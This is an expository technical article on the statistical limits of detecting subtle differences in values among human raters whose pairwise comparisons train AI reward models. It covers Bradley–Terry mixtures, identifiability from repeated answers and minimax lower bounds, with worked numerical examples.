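# Statistical limits on detecting subtle value differences among human raters

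## Rater feedback, noise and what it means to detect a difference

Developers of AI language models show a person, called a rater, two responses to the same prompt and record which one the rater thinks is better. Each such choice is called a comparison. Developers collect many thousands of comparisons from many raters, then train the model towards the kind of response that raters chose.

Some differences in what raters value are obvious to anyone who reads their answers. Others are slight. For example, one group may favour caution a little more than another, by less than each rater's own answers vary from day to day. There is a statistical limit on how small a difference analysts can detect in a given set of answers, whatever method they use. The limit depends on how many raters there are, how many comparisons each makes, how many separate things they care about, how noisy their answers are,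 and whether anyone recorded which group each rater belongs to.

### From comparisons to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual training procedure. A model that can already predict text first learns to imitate good answers written by people. Developers then collect raters' comparisons of responses and fit a reward model, a program that gives any response a single score, so that the responses raters preferred tend to score higher. The reward model is often a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a number. Finally, developers train the original language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. At this stage, raters' values affect the model only through the score.

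Most developers fit a single reward model, called a pooled model, to everybody. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, liken this to inventing a single user who holds the average preference. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A pooled model can always give the answer that the 51% prefer, or it can alternate between the two and disappoint everyone about half the time. To do better, a developer must first detect that the minority preference exists.

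### The Bradley–Terry model with a value vector

Describe each response by d numbers, its features: how thorough it is, how warm, how cautious and so on. A rater's value vector *w* holds the weight that the rater puts on each feature. Write *x* for the features of response A minus those of response B. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that the rater chooses A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

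The logit, or log-odds, of choosing A is w·x, the sum of each weight times its feature difference. At a logit of zero, both options are equally likely, and near zero a shift of 0.1 logits changes the probability of choosing A by about 2.5 percentage points. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Fitting *w* to data is a logistic regression on feature differences. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged, because the model uses only the difference between them.

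Two raters, Ana and Ben, judge responses on thoroughness and warmth. Ana's weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and Ben's are 0.5 and 0.5. If response A is one unit more thorough than response B and one unit less warm, Ana's logit is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so she chooses A 55% of the time. Ben's logit is zero, so he chooses A 50% of the time. If A is instead one unit better on both features, both logits equal 1 and both raters choose A 73% of the time, so even a million such comparisons would not reveal how their values differ. A difference in values shows only on pairs that trade off the features the raters weigh differently.

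The number of features, d, is very large if they come straight from a language model's internal representation. Liu and colleagues list 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. Barreto and colleagues instead learn a set of features that all raters share, so each new person adds only a set of weights.

The Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly if the rater perceives each response's score plus a random error, picks whichever total is larger, and the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, make the size of the error explicit by dividing the logit by a noise parameter σ. Doubling σ turns Ana's 0.2 into 0.1 and her 55% into 52.5%. A rater with weak preferences and little noise can therefore give the same answers as one with strong preferences and more noise. Shah and colleagues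 also proved that, when every item has its own unknown quality, the best achievable squared error, on a scale suited to predicting new comparisons, grows as σ² times the number of unknowns divided by the number of comparisons.

The noise is considerable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 choices three days later and picked the same response only 68.0% of the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) warn in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that such momentary randomness can be mistaken for disagreement between people. The model also cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can produce that cycle.

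### Detection, estimation and assignment

Suppose a developer pools answers from several groups of raters without recording which group each rater belongs to. The pooled answers then come from a mixture of the groups. With two groups of equal size, the chance that a randomly drawn rater chooses A is the average of the two groups' Bradley–Terry probabilities. The separation is the distance between the groups' value vectors. In a symmetric split, each group is at distance r from the common mean, so the separation is 2r. If half the raters shared Ana's weights and half shared Ben's, the separation would be about 0.14 and r about 0.07.

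There are three tasks, each more ambitious than the last. Detection means determining whether the raters form distinct groups, estimation means learning what each group values, and assignment means placing each rater in the right group. One task can be possible even when another is impossible.

Suppose 1,000 raters each judge twenty pairs of responses, one cautious and one bold. Half the raters choose the cautious response 55% of the time and half choose it 45% of the time. If all the raters chose it 50% of the time, the number of cautious choices per rater would have a variance of 5, but the split raises the variance to 5.95. Chance moves the measured variance by only about 0.2 in a sample this size, so the difference between raters is detectable. An analyst who assumes two equal groups, equally far from 50%, can also use the excess variance to estimate the 55% rate to within about 0.6 percentage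 points.

Twenty answers are too few to assign a rater to a group reliably. The best possible rule puts a rater with eleven or more cautious choices in the cautious group and flips a coin at exactly ten. It is right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Recruiting a million more raters would not help, because only a rater's own answers give information about that rater's group. Collecting two hundred answers from each rater would raise the accuracy to about 92%.

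Karl Pearson met the same situation when he fitted a mixture of two bell curves to measurements of crabs from the Bay of Naples. *Moment Varieties of Gaussian Mixtures* (2015) reports that the fitted curves have means of 0.633 and 0.657 and standard deviations of 0.018 and 0.012, with 41.4% of the crabs in the group with the lower mean. Even someone who knew all these numbers exactly would assign about one crab in five to the wrong group. *Sample Complexity of Weak-Signal Latent-Variable Models* (Balanov, Bendory and Edidin, 2026) describes this as typical of weak signals, where the hidden label behind a single observation usually can't be recovered, but it may still be possible to estimate the population's parameters from a large enough sample.

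### How to prove that no method can succeed

Failing to find groups among raters proves little, because a better method might find them. A lower bound is a proof that covers every possible method. The standard way to derive one is to imagine two worlds, for example one in which all raters share a value vector and one in which they form two groups. A data set y has probability P(y) in the first world and Q(y) in the second. A test is a rule for guessing from y which world produced it.

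For each possible data set y, the test must name one of the two worlds, so it errs if the other is the true one. This adds at least the smaller of P(y) and Q(y) to the sum of the test's error probabilities in the two worlds. Over all possible data sets, these minimums add up to the overlap of the two distributions, so the sum of the error probabilities can never be less than that overlap.

Three measures of distance between P and Q do the work. Total variation is half the summed gap between the probabilities, and the overlap is exactly one minus it:

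TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities when P is the true world:

KL = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

Chi-square divergence is the squared gap relative to Q:

χ² = Σ (P(y) − Q(y))² / Q(y)

Total variation is the quantity of interest, but it is awkward to compute for thousands of answers at once. Kullback–Leibler divergence is easy to compute, because its value for N independent answers is N times its value for one. Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ KL/2, then gives an upper bound on total variation. When P is an average over hidden groups, the Kullback–Leibler divergence involves the logarithm of an average, which is hard to handle. Chi-square is useful in that case because it avoids the logarithm and is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

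Limits on testing also limit estimation, by an argument known as Le Cam's two-point method. Suppose two candidate value vectors lie more than 2ε apart. No estimate can be within ε of both, so a method that reliably came within ε of the truth could also be used to tell the two apart. If no test can reliably tell them apart with the available data, then no estimation method can reliably come within ε of the truth.

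### One coin

On the pair that divides them, Ben's choice is like the toss of a fair coin, and Ana's is like the toss of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. For a single toss, the total variation between the two is 0.05, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.0050 and the chi-square divergence is 0.010. The two distributions overlap by 0.95, so one toss gives almost no information about which coin was tossed.

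For a test to err at most 10% of the time in either world, the overlap must fall to 0.2, which means a total variation of at least 0.8. Pinsker's inequality says the square of the total variation, here 0.64, can be no more than N × 0.0050 / 2, so N must be at least 256 tosses. This bound also applies to tests that use streaks and patterns in the order of the tosses. The true requirement is higher because Pinsker's inequality is loose. The best test counts heads, and it needs about 650 tosses. The table repeats the calculation for other coins.

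| Chance of heads, against a fair coin | Distance from even, in logits | Tosses below which the proof rules out success | Tosses at which counting heads succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 64 | about 160 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 256 | about 650 |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 1,024 | about 2,600 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 6,400 | about 16,400 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of tosses needed, both in the proof and in practice. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on learning by trial, works through the same example with rougher constants and shows only that 99% reliability takes more than 25 tosses of the 55% coin. This bound is of little practical use, but its inverse-square form is right. *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011) states that the number of tosses both necessary and sufficient is of order log(1/δ)/ε², where ε is the gap and δ is the tolerated chance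 of error. The number of tosses therefore grows much more slowly with reliability than with resolution. Going from 10% errors to 1% raises the count for the 55% coin from about 650 to about 2,150, whereas a gap ten times smaller would raise it a hundredfold.

Bounds like these are usually called "minimax" bounds. Every method has a world where it does worst, and the minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee. For two worlds it is at least half their overlap, an inequality of Le Cam's that *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives. A difference between two groups of raters might be easier to detect than the bound suggests if they differ on exactly the trade-off that most of the comparisons pose. A developer cannot count on that without already knowing how the groups differ.

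### The question in numbers

Public data sets differ widely in which comparisons between raters they allow. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs of responses with four answers to each, or about 41,800 answers. If those answers were all tosses of a single coin, they would be enough to detect a tilt of 0.6 percentage points from 50%, or 0.025 logits. In PRISM, each conversation has one participant, so no two people judge the same pair. HelpSteer2 doesn't include a record of who answered.

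A difference between groups of raters is harder to detect than a bias in a coin. The answers come from n people who give m comparisons each, and raising m cannot fully make up for a small n. Barreto and colleagues bounded the error of a reward model that adapts to individuals, and found that more comparisons from the same raters leave a floor that only more raters can lower. The groups may also differ in any of d directions, most of which a given pair does not test. When nobody has labelled the groups, the amount of data needed can grow as the inverse fourth power of the difference, rather than the inverse square as with the coin. The two cases to compare are a single population of raters who share one value vector, and a population split into two groups, each at distance r from the common mean. The question is how small r can become, given n, m, d and the noise, before no test can tell the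 two cases apart.

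## What one answer per rater hides, and what a few answers recover

If each rater gives only one answer, some differences in values stay hidden however large they are and however many raters the developer recruits. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) give a short proof in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Suppose half the raters have the value vector w and the other half have its opposite, −w. On a pair with feature difference x, the first half choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)), and the second half choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(w·x)). These probabilities add up to 1, so their average is 50% on every pair a developer could show.

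Raters who care about none of the features also choose A 50% of the time on every pair. The two populations therefore produce data with the same distribution, and no test can tell them apart better than chance. Even if raters held stronger opinions, say w·x = 5, and each picked their favourite 99% of the time, the pooled result would still be 50%.

Partial cancellation is just as misleading. One rater with w and one with −w contribute the same pooled probabilities as two indifferent raters, so a population with 60% at w and 40% at −w looks the same as one with 20% at w and 80% indifferent. Training a model towards w would please 20% of the second population and bother nobody, but it would go against what 40% of the first population want.

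Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that such data determine only the probability, for each prompt and pair of responses, that one response beats the other. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these probabilities only if the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Mixtures usually break this rule. In the 60/40 population, let A, B and C be evenly spaced, with w·x equal to 2 for each step. A then beats B 57.6% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Under the rule, A would beat C 64.9% of the time, but the true figure is 59.6%.

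Pukdee and colleagues show that when the rule fails, fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives the closest available approximation in Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The scores in a pooled model can therefore depend on which pairs the developer collected, even if the raters and their values stay the same.

### One choice among three responses

Opposing preferences that cancel out when raters choose between two responses can be detected when they choose among three. Suppose one response is cautious, one is bold and one is halfway between. Half the raters favour caution by one logit per step, and half favour boldness by the same amount. When raters compare any two of these responses, each response gets 50% of the pooled choices. When they choose among all three, both groups tend to pass over the middle one, which gets 24.5% of the choices,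 compared with a third if raters were indifferent.

Raters who all mildly disliked the middle response could also produce this 24.5%. But they would choose it only about 39% of the time when it was paired with either of the other responses, so adding pairwise choices can distinguish the two explanations.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a general theorem that Jeremy Fox and co-authors proved in 2012. One choice per rater identifies the whole distribution of value vectors, meaning that no other distribution gives the same probabilities, under four conditions:

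- Each rater chooses among at least three responses.
- The features of the responses vary freely over some region around zero.
- The responses a rater sees do not depend on that rater's values.
- Extreme value vectors are rare enough for the distribution's moments (the averages of its powers) to pin it down. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.

The theorem also assumes that the logit formula is exactly right. In simulations with two exactly opposed personality types, the clustering method of Chidambaram and colleagues worked better for both types with choices among three options than with choices between two.

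Identification assumes an unlimited supply of raters, and the number needed in practice rises steeply as the difference shrinks. At one logit per step, about 170 three-way choices are enough to tell the divided population from the indifferent one with 10% error rates. At 0.1 logits per step, the middle response's share falls by only 0.11 percentage points, so the same test requires about 1.2 million choices.

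### Raters with no preference

A 50% result can also come from raters who have no preference but must pick something. Saravanan and colleagues allow for this in a model of a single pair of responses. Each time a rater compares the pair, they prefer A, B or neither, with probabilities that stay the same for that rater. "Neither" covers ties, refusals and responses that the rater cannot compare. If the form offers only A and B, the model assumes that a rater who prefers neither is equally likely to pick either one.

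A rater's lean is the chance that they prefer A minus the chance that they prefer B, so it runs from −1 to 1. Across raters, the mean preference μ is the average lean, and the persistent disagreement τ is the variance of the lean. The non-binary mass α is the average chance that a rater prefers neither.

With one anonymous answer per rater, the share choosing A is (1 + μ) / 2. This reveals μ but only limits the other two quantities:

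α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Both limits hold because a rater who prefers neither with probability a can lean by at most 1 − a. Averaging this bound over raters gives the limit on α. Each lean is between −1 and 1, so its square is no larger than its absolute value. The average squared lean, which equals μ² + τ, is therefore at most 1 − α, and this gives the limit on τ.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits can occur. τ is 0 when all raters have the same probabilities, and it is as large as possible when each rater always prefers A, always prefers B or never has a preference. Mixing these two populations gives every value in between.

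Suppose 70% of answers favour A, so that μ is 0.4. This could be because every rater chooses A 70% of the time, because 70% of raters always choose A and 30% always choose B (which makes τ equal to 0.84), or because 40% always choose A and the other 60% have no preference. HelpSteer2 has no record of who answered, so adding more answers to it would not help distinguish these cases.

The same ambiguity gives three quite different worlds behind a 50/50 result:

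| World | Raters | μ, τ, α | Same answer when asked twice | Use of a "no preference" button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Everyone's preference changes at random from one occasion to the next | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Split | Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 0, 1, 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Undecided | Nobody has a preference | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |

To tell all three worlds apart, a developer needs both to ask raters twice, which identifies the split world, and to offer a "no preference" button, which identifies the undecided world.

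It is optimistic to assume that raters with no preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. Suppose 30% of raters have no preference, 70% of those choose whichever response comes first, and the remaining raters split evenly between the two responses. The first response then gets 56% of the choices although the mean preference is zero. Showing the responses in random order removes this bias, but not a habit of picking, say, the longer response when in doubt. If the bias is unknown, we cannot recover even μ from anonymous answers.

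### Asking the same rater twice

Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Two answers differ with probability (1 − the average of their product) / 2. For answers from two different raters, the average product is μ². For two answers from one rater, it is the average squared lean, μ² + τ. Subtracting one probability from the other gives an identity that Saravanan and colleagues prove for any population:

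disagreement between raters − disagreement within a rater = τ / 2

In the 70% example, two different raters disagree 42% of the time. If a single rater asked twice also gives different answers 42% of the time, there is no persistent disagreement between raters. If a single rater's answers differ only 30% of the time, τ is 0.24.

When raters' values differ only subtly, they disagree with each other only slightly more often than with their own earlier answers. In the earlier population, where half the raters choose the cautious response 55% of the time and half 45%, the leans are 0.1 and −0.1, so τ is 0.01. Different raters disagree 50% of the time, and a rater disagrees with their own earlier answer 49.5% of the time. Detecting that half-point gap with 10% error rates takes about 65,700 raters who each answer twice. Halving the leans divides τ by four and multiplies the number of raters needed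 by sixteen.

More answers per rater help a great deal, because twenty answers form 190 pairs. The 1,000 raters in the earlier example supplied 190,000 pairs, which is why the split was detectable with so few people.

The identity requires a rater's two answers to be independent, given that rater's stable probabilities. Memory breaks this condition. Suppose a rater repeats the first answer from memory with probability ρ and otherwise answers afresh. The measured persistent disagreement is then

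τ + ρ (1 − μ² − τ)

If raters in the coin-toss world always remember and repeat their first answer, they produce the same data as raters in the split world. Even a little memory can imitate a subtle difference. If raters with no lasting preference recall and repeat just 1% of their answers, the measured τ is 0.01, the same as in the 55/45 population without memory. Adding raters does not correct this error, and it makes the false finding look more certain.

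Persistent disagreement, even when correctly detected, may mean that the raters hold different values or that some of them consistently interpreted the instructions differently.

### When to average, personalise or ask again

Saravanan and colleagues also bound the error in estimating τ. With n₂ raters who answer twice and n₁ separate anonymous answers, the chance that the estimate misses by more than ε is at most

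2e^(−n₂ε²/8) + 2e^(−n₁ε²/32)

For measuring the 55/45 population's τ to within 0.005 with 90% confidence, the formula gives about 1.2 million repeat pairs and 4.7 million single answers. This is far more than the 65,700 pairs above, partly because the bound covers every possible population and partly because the smaller figure is for an analyst who already knows that the pooled result is 50%.

They turn the estimates into a rule for each pair of responses. If α is above a chosen threshold, the developer should query, either by collecting richer feedback or by declining to draw a conclusion. If α is low but τ is above its threshold, the developer should personalise. If both are low, the developer should denoise, treating the disagreement as random and averaging it away. α comes first because it is safer to ask again than to act on preferences that raters may not have.

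Their experiment tested this rule on 360 simulated pairs of responses, with both thresholds set to 0.15. The pairs were split into three equal sets, each with a different correct action. τ and α were both 0.02 in the first set, τ was 0.35 in the second, and α was 0.35 in the third. All three sets had the same range of mean preferences. Each pair of responses received 512 anonymous answers, plus between 2 and 64 repeat pairs and the same number of answers with a "no preference" option.

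With repeats alone, the rule identified the cases for personalising but confused querying with denoising. With the "no preference" option alone, it identified the cases for querying but confused personalising with denoising. It identified all three only when it used both. With the anonymous answers alone, accuracy was one-third by design, because the rule for that case always selected denoising.

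The simulated raters followed the model exactly, so the experiment shows how the method works when its assumptions hold, but gives no evidence that they hold for people. With 64 repeat pairs, chance error also typically throws off the estimate of τ by about 0.12, enough to push roughly one in seven of the cases that call for denoising over the threshold. The published bound requires about 18,900 repeat pairs for each pair of responses to guarantee a 90% chance of taking the right action on all 360 pairs.

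In an evenly divided population, a threshold of τ = 0.15 corresponds to groups that choose A about 69% and 31% of the time. Under the experiment's settings, the correct action is to average away any milder even split, even if the developer has measured it perfectly.

### What a few answers reveal about the spread of views

The variance of raters' views doesn't show whether everyone differs a little or a few people differ a lot, which a developer may also want to know. Tian, Kong and Valiant study this problem with coins in *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017).

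Suppose there are many coins, each with its own chance p of landing heads, and someone flips each coin twice. A quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter tails twice, a quarter heads then tails, and a quarter tails then heads. Half the flips were heads, so the average p is one half. The chance of getting one head and one tail, 2p(1 − p), is greatest when p is one half, so if p varied between coins, mixed results would have been rarer than matching ones. Almost all the coins must therefore be nearly fair, even those that landed heads twice, although you would estimate from a coin's two heads alone that it always lands heads.

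With m answers per rater, only the first m moments of the distribution of p can be estimated. These are the averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵐ. The chance of getting any particular number of heads in m flips depends only on these averages, so two populations that share them can't be distinguished, however many raters take part.

Two populations of raters choose between cautious and bold responses. In the divided population, half the raters choose the cautious response 60% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time. In the population with extremists, 96% of raters choose the cautious response half the time, 2% always choose it and 2% never do. The table gives the share of raters in each population who give the same answer every time.

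| Answers per rater | Divided population | Population with extremists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 52% |
| 3 | 28% | 28% |
| 4 | 15.5% | 16.0% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 4.2% |

Both populations have the same mean and variance, and both are symmetric, so their third moments match too. With three answers per rater, the two populations therefore produce indistinguishable data. The difference in the data is slight with four answers per rater and clear with ten.

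Tian and colleagues measure error by earth mover's distance, the smallest average change in raters' probabilities that would turn one distribution into another. If everyone's true probability is 50%, an estimate that puts everyone at 45% is off by 0.05. The two populations in the table are 0.112 apart, so with three answers per rater, any estimate must be at least half that distance, 0.056, from one of them.

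Choosing the hardest pair of populations for each m gives a general lower bound. Tian and colleagues show that there are always two distributions with the same first m moments that lie at least 1/(2m) apart. For any method, there is therefore some population on which the expected error exceeds

1 / (4m)

whatever the number of raters. With five answers each the floor is 5 percentage points, and with twenty it is 1.25. For comparison, the 55/45 population is 5 percentage points away from one in which everyone is at 50%.

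They also give a method whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, the best possible rate. It estimates each moment and then searches for a distribution that matches them all. But its guarantee includes an extra term that grows like 3^m and shrinks only with the square root of the number of raters. With ten answers per rater, this term makes the guarantee meaningless even if everyone on Earth is a rater.

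Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, analyse a more practical method, which picks the distribution that makes the observed answers most probable. The psychologist F. M. Lord had posed the same problem in the 1960s, when he wanted to know how ability varied among people who had each taken a short test. Vinayak and colleagues prove that the error is of order 1/m as long as m is at most of order log n, where n is the number of raters. For larger m it is of order

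1 / √(m log n)

and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Going from a thousand raters to a million only doubles log n, so it reduces the error by the same factor as doubling the number of answers from each rater. Their proof that the method reaches this rate covers m up to roughly n to the power 2/9, or about twenty answers each for a million raters. They conjecture that it holds much further.

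Plotting each rater's own percentage, the obvious approach, does worse. Its error is of order 1/√m even with unlimited raters. If everyone's true probability were 50% and each rater gave twenty answers, half the raters would still appear to favour one response by at least 60 to 40. A developer who relied on the plot would wrongly conclude that the raters' opinions varied widely.

### How many answers it takes to identify a few groups

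The 1/(4m) floor applies when views can be distributed in any way. If the raters fall into a small number of groups, a few answers from each rater can identify the groups exactly, given enough raters. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, prove that 2k − 1 answers per rater are enough to identify any k groups, and that 2k − 2 are sometimes too few.

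Identifying how a population divides into two groups takes at least three answers per rater. With only two, the divided population above looks the same as one in which 20% of raters choose the cautious response 30% of the time and 80% choose it 55% of the time, because both have a mean of 50% and the same variance. A developer could not tell an even division from a small minority with stronger views. With three answers, the share of raters who choose the cautious response every time is 14.0% in the evenly divided population and 13.85% in the other. This difference makes the populations distinguishable in principle, but only with a very large number of raters.

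"Identify" here means only that no other explanation with the same number of groups or fewer fits the data. An explanation with more groups may still fit. For example, the population with extremists has three groups, but at three answers per rater it exactly matches the evenly divided population, which has two. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022) report in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* that, for a population of k groups, 2k answers per rater rule out every alternative, however many groups it has. For two groups that means four answers, the number at which the columns of the table begin to differ.

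Fewer answers per rater can be enough when each answer has more than two options. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher show that m answers per rater identify k groups if 2k − 1 ≤ (j − 1)m, provided that any j of the groups' answer distributions are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted combination of the others. With two options, j cannot exceed 2, so four groups require seven answers. With three options, j can be 3, and four answers are enough for four groups. If all the groups' distributions are linearly independent, three answers identify any number of groups and four rule out every alternative.

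All these theorems assume that a rater's answers are independent draws from one distribution. Real raters usually judge a different pair each time, but the theorems still apply if the developer assigns pairs at random and counts the pair and the choice together as one answer. This makes many answers possible, and the groups' distributions will usually be linearly independent if the pool has many more pairs than groups. Three or four comparisons per rater would then be enough in principle, as long as the developer records which answers came from the same person.

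Learning one rater's value vector takes much more data. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a rater's choice probabilities determine the vector if the rater has judged enough pairs to cover all d dimensions. With the features of the smallest GPT-2, that takes at least 768 comparisons. One answer per pair would still not be enough, because it does not reveal the rater's probability of choosing A.

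### Mixtures that are usually identifiable

If nobody records which answers came from the same rater, the developer again has only pooled probabilities, in which opposite groups can cancel. Exact cancellation is a special case, however. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pooled comparisons identify almost every mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups if there are at least five items and raters compare every pair.

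Counting equations makes this plausible. Five items form ten pairs, so the data supply ten probabilities for nine unknowns: four relative scores for each group, and the share of raters in one of the groups. Four items would supply only six probabilities for seven unknowns. Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues treat the problem as a system of polynomial equations. They use algebra software to check that one well-chosen example has a unique solution, apart from swapping the names of the groups, and then prove that the same holds for almost all other cases.

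Mathematicians call this generic identifiability. It is weaker than strict identifiability, which requires every mixture to have a unique solution, because it allows a set of exceptions with measure zero. Someone who picked the scores and shares at random would hit an exception with probability zero. A mixture of w and −w is an exception at any ratio, so the theorem of Zhang and colleagues is consistent with the proof of Chidambaram and colleagues. The theorem also depends heavily on assuming exactly two groups, whereas Chidambaram and colleagues allow value vectors to vary in any way.

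Generic identifiability helps little with subtle differences, because it also fails when two groups have identical values. Any division of raters between the groups then fits the data equally well, and groups with nearly identical values come close to the same ambiguity. Suppose that, on some pair, two equally sized groups are each 0.1 logits from their common mean. Their pooled probability then differs by at most 0.05 percentage points from that of a single group at the mean. An analyst who knew exactly which shift to look for would still need more than four million answers to that pair to detect it with 10% error rates.

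## How far apart unlabelled groups must be to be found

In the last example, an analyst needed more than four million answers to find two groups that were each 0.1 logits from their common mean. At half that distance, the analyst would need more than 64 million. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse fourth power of the distance, because the groups' effect on the pooled answers shrinks with the square of the distance, and the number needed grows with the inverse square of that effect.

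Statisticians usually study this law in a simpler model, a Gaussian mixture, in which each rater supplies one measurement of their value vector with normally distributed noise added. The same fourth power applies to comparisons, where the noise is in the raters' choices.

### Two groups on a line

Suppose raters' values are measured along one dimension, with an overall mean of zero. If all raters share the same values, their measurements differ only by noise, which has a standard deviation of 1. If the raters form two equal groups, half have a true value of r and half have −r, with the same noise. Each group's distance from the mean, r, is therefore measured in standard deviations of the noise.

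At r = 0.1, the two bell curves overlap almost completely. Even someone who knew both curves exactly would assign only 54% of raters to the right group. A histogram of the measurements would not show two groups either, because the pooled curve has two peaks only when r is greater than 1.

The chi-square divergence gives the limit on detection. Divide the probability density of a measurement x in the divided population by its density in the single one. The ratio is

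e^(−r²/2) cosh(rx)

where cosh(z) is the average of e^z and e^(−z). Chi-square is the average of the squared ratio over the single population, minus 1. Since cosh²(rx) equals (1 + cosh(2rx)) / 2, and cosh(2rx) averages e^(2r²) over a standard bell curve, the result is

χ² = cosh(r²) − 1 ≈ r⁴/2

The divergence has no r² term because the two groups shift the mean in opposite directions and the shifts cancel. Their leading effect is to raise the variance from 1 to 1 + r², and the divergence depends on the square of that increase.

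The Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most χ², so for n raters it is at most about n r⁴/2. By the same steps as for the coin, Pinsker's inequality then implies that 10% error rates require at least 2.56/r⁴ raters. At r = 0.1, no test with fewer than 25,600 raters can achieve those error rates. A simple test that compares the variance of the measurements with the variance of the noise succeeds with about 130,000. If someone had recorded each rater's group, about 660 would be enough.

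Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau (2013), in *Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means*, extend the law to groups of unequal size whose common mean is unknown. If a share ε of raters belongs to one group and the groups are Δ apart, the mixture adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance. They prove that no test is reliable unless this extra variance is at least of order 1/√n, and that the variance test works at that order. At the same distance, finding a 10% minority takes about eight times as many raters as finding an even split.

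The law changes if the analyst already knows what one of the groups values. Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau (2015), in *Multidimensional two-component Gaussian mixtures detection*, consider a known baseline population from which a share ε of raters may differ by a vector μ. This difference moves the overall mean away from the known baseline by εμ. In d dimensions, detection with n raters becomes possible once ε times the length of μ reaches the order of d^(1/4)/√n. For fixed ε and d, the number of raters needed therefore grows as the inverse square of the length of μ. A developer would need to know the baseline group's values exactly and in advance to benefit from this.

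### An unknown direction among many

Raters' values usually vary along many dimensions, and the analyst doesn't know which combination of them divides the groups. Let the groups sit at r*u* and −r*u*, where *u* is an unknown direction in d dimensions. To find the limit, compare the single population with an average over all possible directions. For n raters,

1 + χ² = average of cosh(r² *u*·*v*)ⁿ ≤ average of exp(n r⁴ (*u*·*v*)² / 2)

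where *u* and *v* are two directions drawn at random. In many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, and (*u*·*v*)² averages 1/d. The divergence therefore stays small until n is of order d/r⁴. Working out the constant shows that no test can keep both error rates at 10% with fewer than about 0.8d/r⁴ raters. At r = 0.1, this is 160,000 raters for 20 dimensions, and about 6 million for the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2.

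An analyst can detect groups at this order of separation by finding the direction in which the measurements vary most. The variance in that direction is the top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances. *Detection and Feature Selection in Sparse Mixture Models* (Verzelen and Arias-Castro, 2014) analyses this test. When there is only one group, chance alone raises the largest variance by about 2√(d/n), so the groups' contribution of r² must be of that size to be detectable.

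*Minimax Theory for High-dimensional Gaussian Mixtures with Sparse Mean Separation* (Azizyan, Singh and Wasserman, 2013) studies the harder task of learning the boundary between two equal groups. It compares a method's assignments with those of an ideal rule that knows both groups' true means. The error is the share of raters whom the two assign differently, after swapping the group names if that lowers the share. This error can fall to zero even when the ideal rule misplaces 46% of raters, as it does at r = 0.1.

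Their method splits the raters at the mean along the direction of greatest variance. For noise with standard deviation σ, and r no larger than σ, its expected error is at most

600 (σ²/r²) √(d log(nd) / n)

provided that n is at least 68 and at least 4d. For any method, there is some pair of groups at least 2r apart on which the expected error is at least

(1/500) × the smaller of 0.069 (σ²/r²) √((d − 1)/n) and 1/4

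provided that d is at least 9 and r is at most 0.1σ. Apart from a logarithm, both bounds depend on n, d and r in the same way. For a fixed error, the number of raters grows as dσ⁴/r⁴.

The theorem's exponents are useful, but its constants are too loose to plan with. For 20 dimensions and r = 0.1σ, the lower bound shows only that with fewer than about 14,600 raters, the worst-case error is at least 0.05%. The upper bound guarantees an error below 10% only with about 260 trillion raters.

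### How the proof works

Azizyan and colleagues use a large family of worlds, because comparing only two can't produce the factor d in this bound. They start with one direction dividing the groups and tilt it slightly, up or down, along each of the other d − 1 dimensions, which gives 2^(d−1) patterns of tilts. The Varshamov–Gilbert bound, a result from coding theory, guarantees a set of at least 2^((d−1)/8) patterns in which any two differ in at least an eighth of the tilted dimensions. With 81 dimensions, the set has at least 1,024 patterns.

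The data barely distinguish the candidates. If two directions form an angle β, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their populations is at most

(r/σ)⁴ (1 − cos β)

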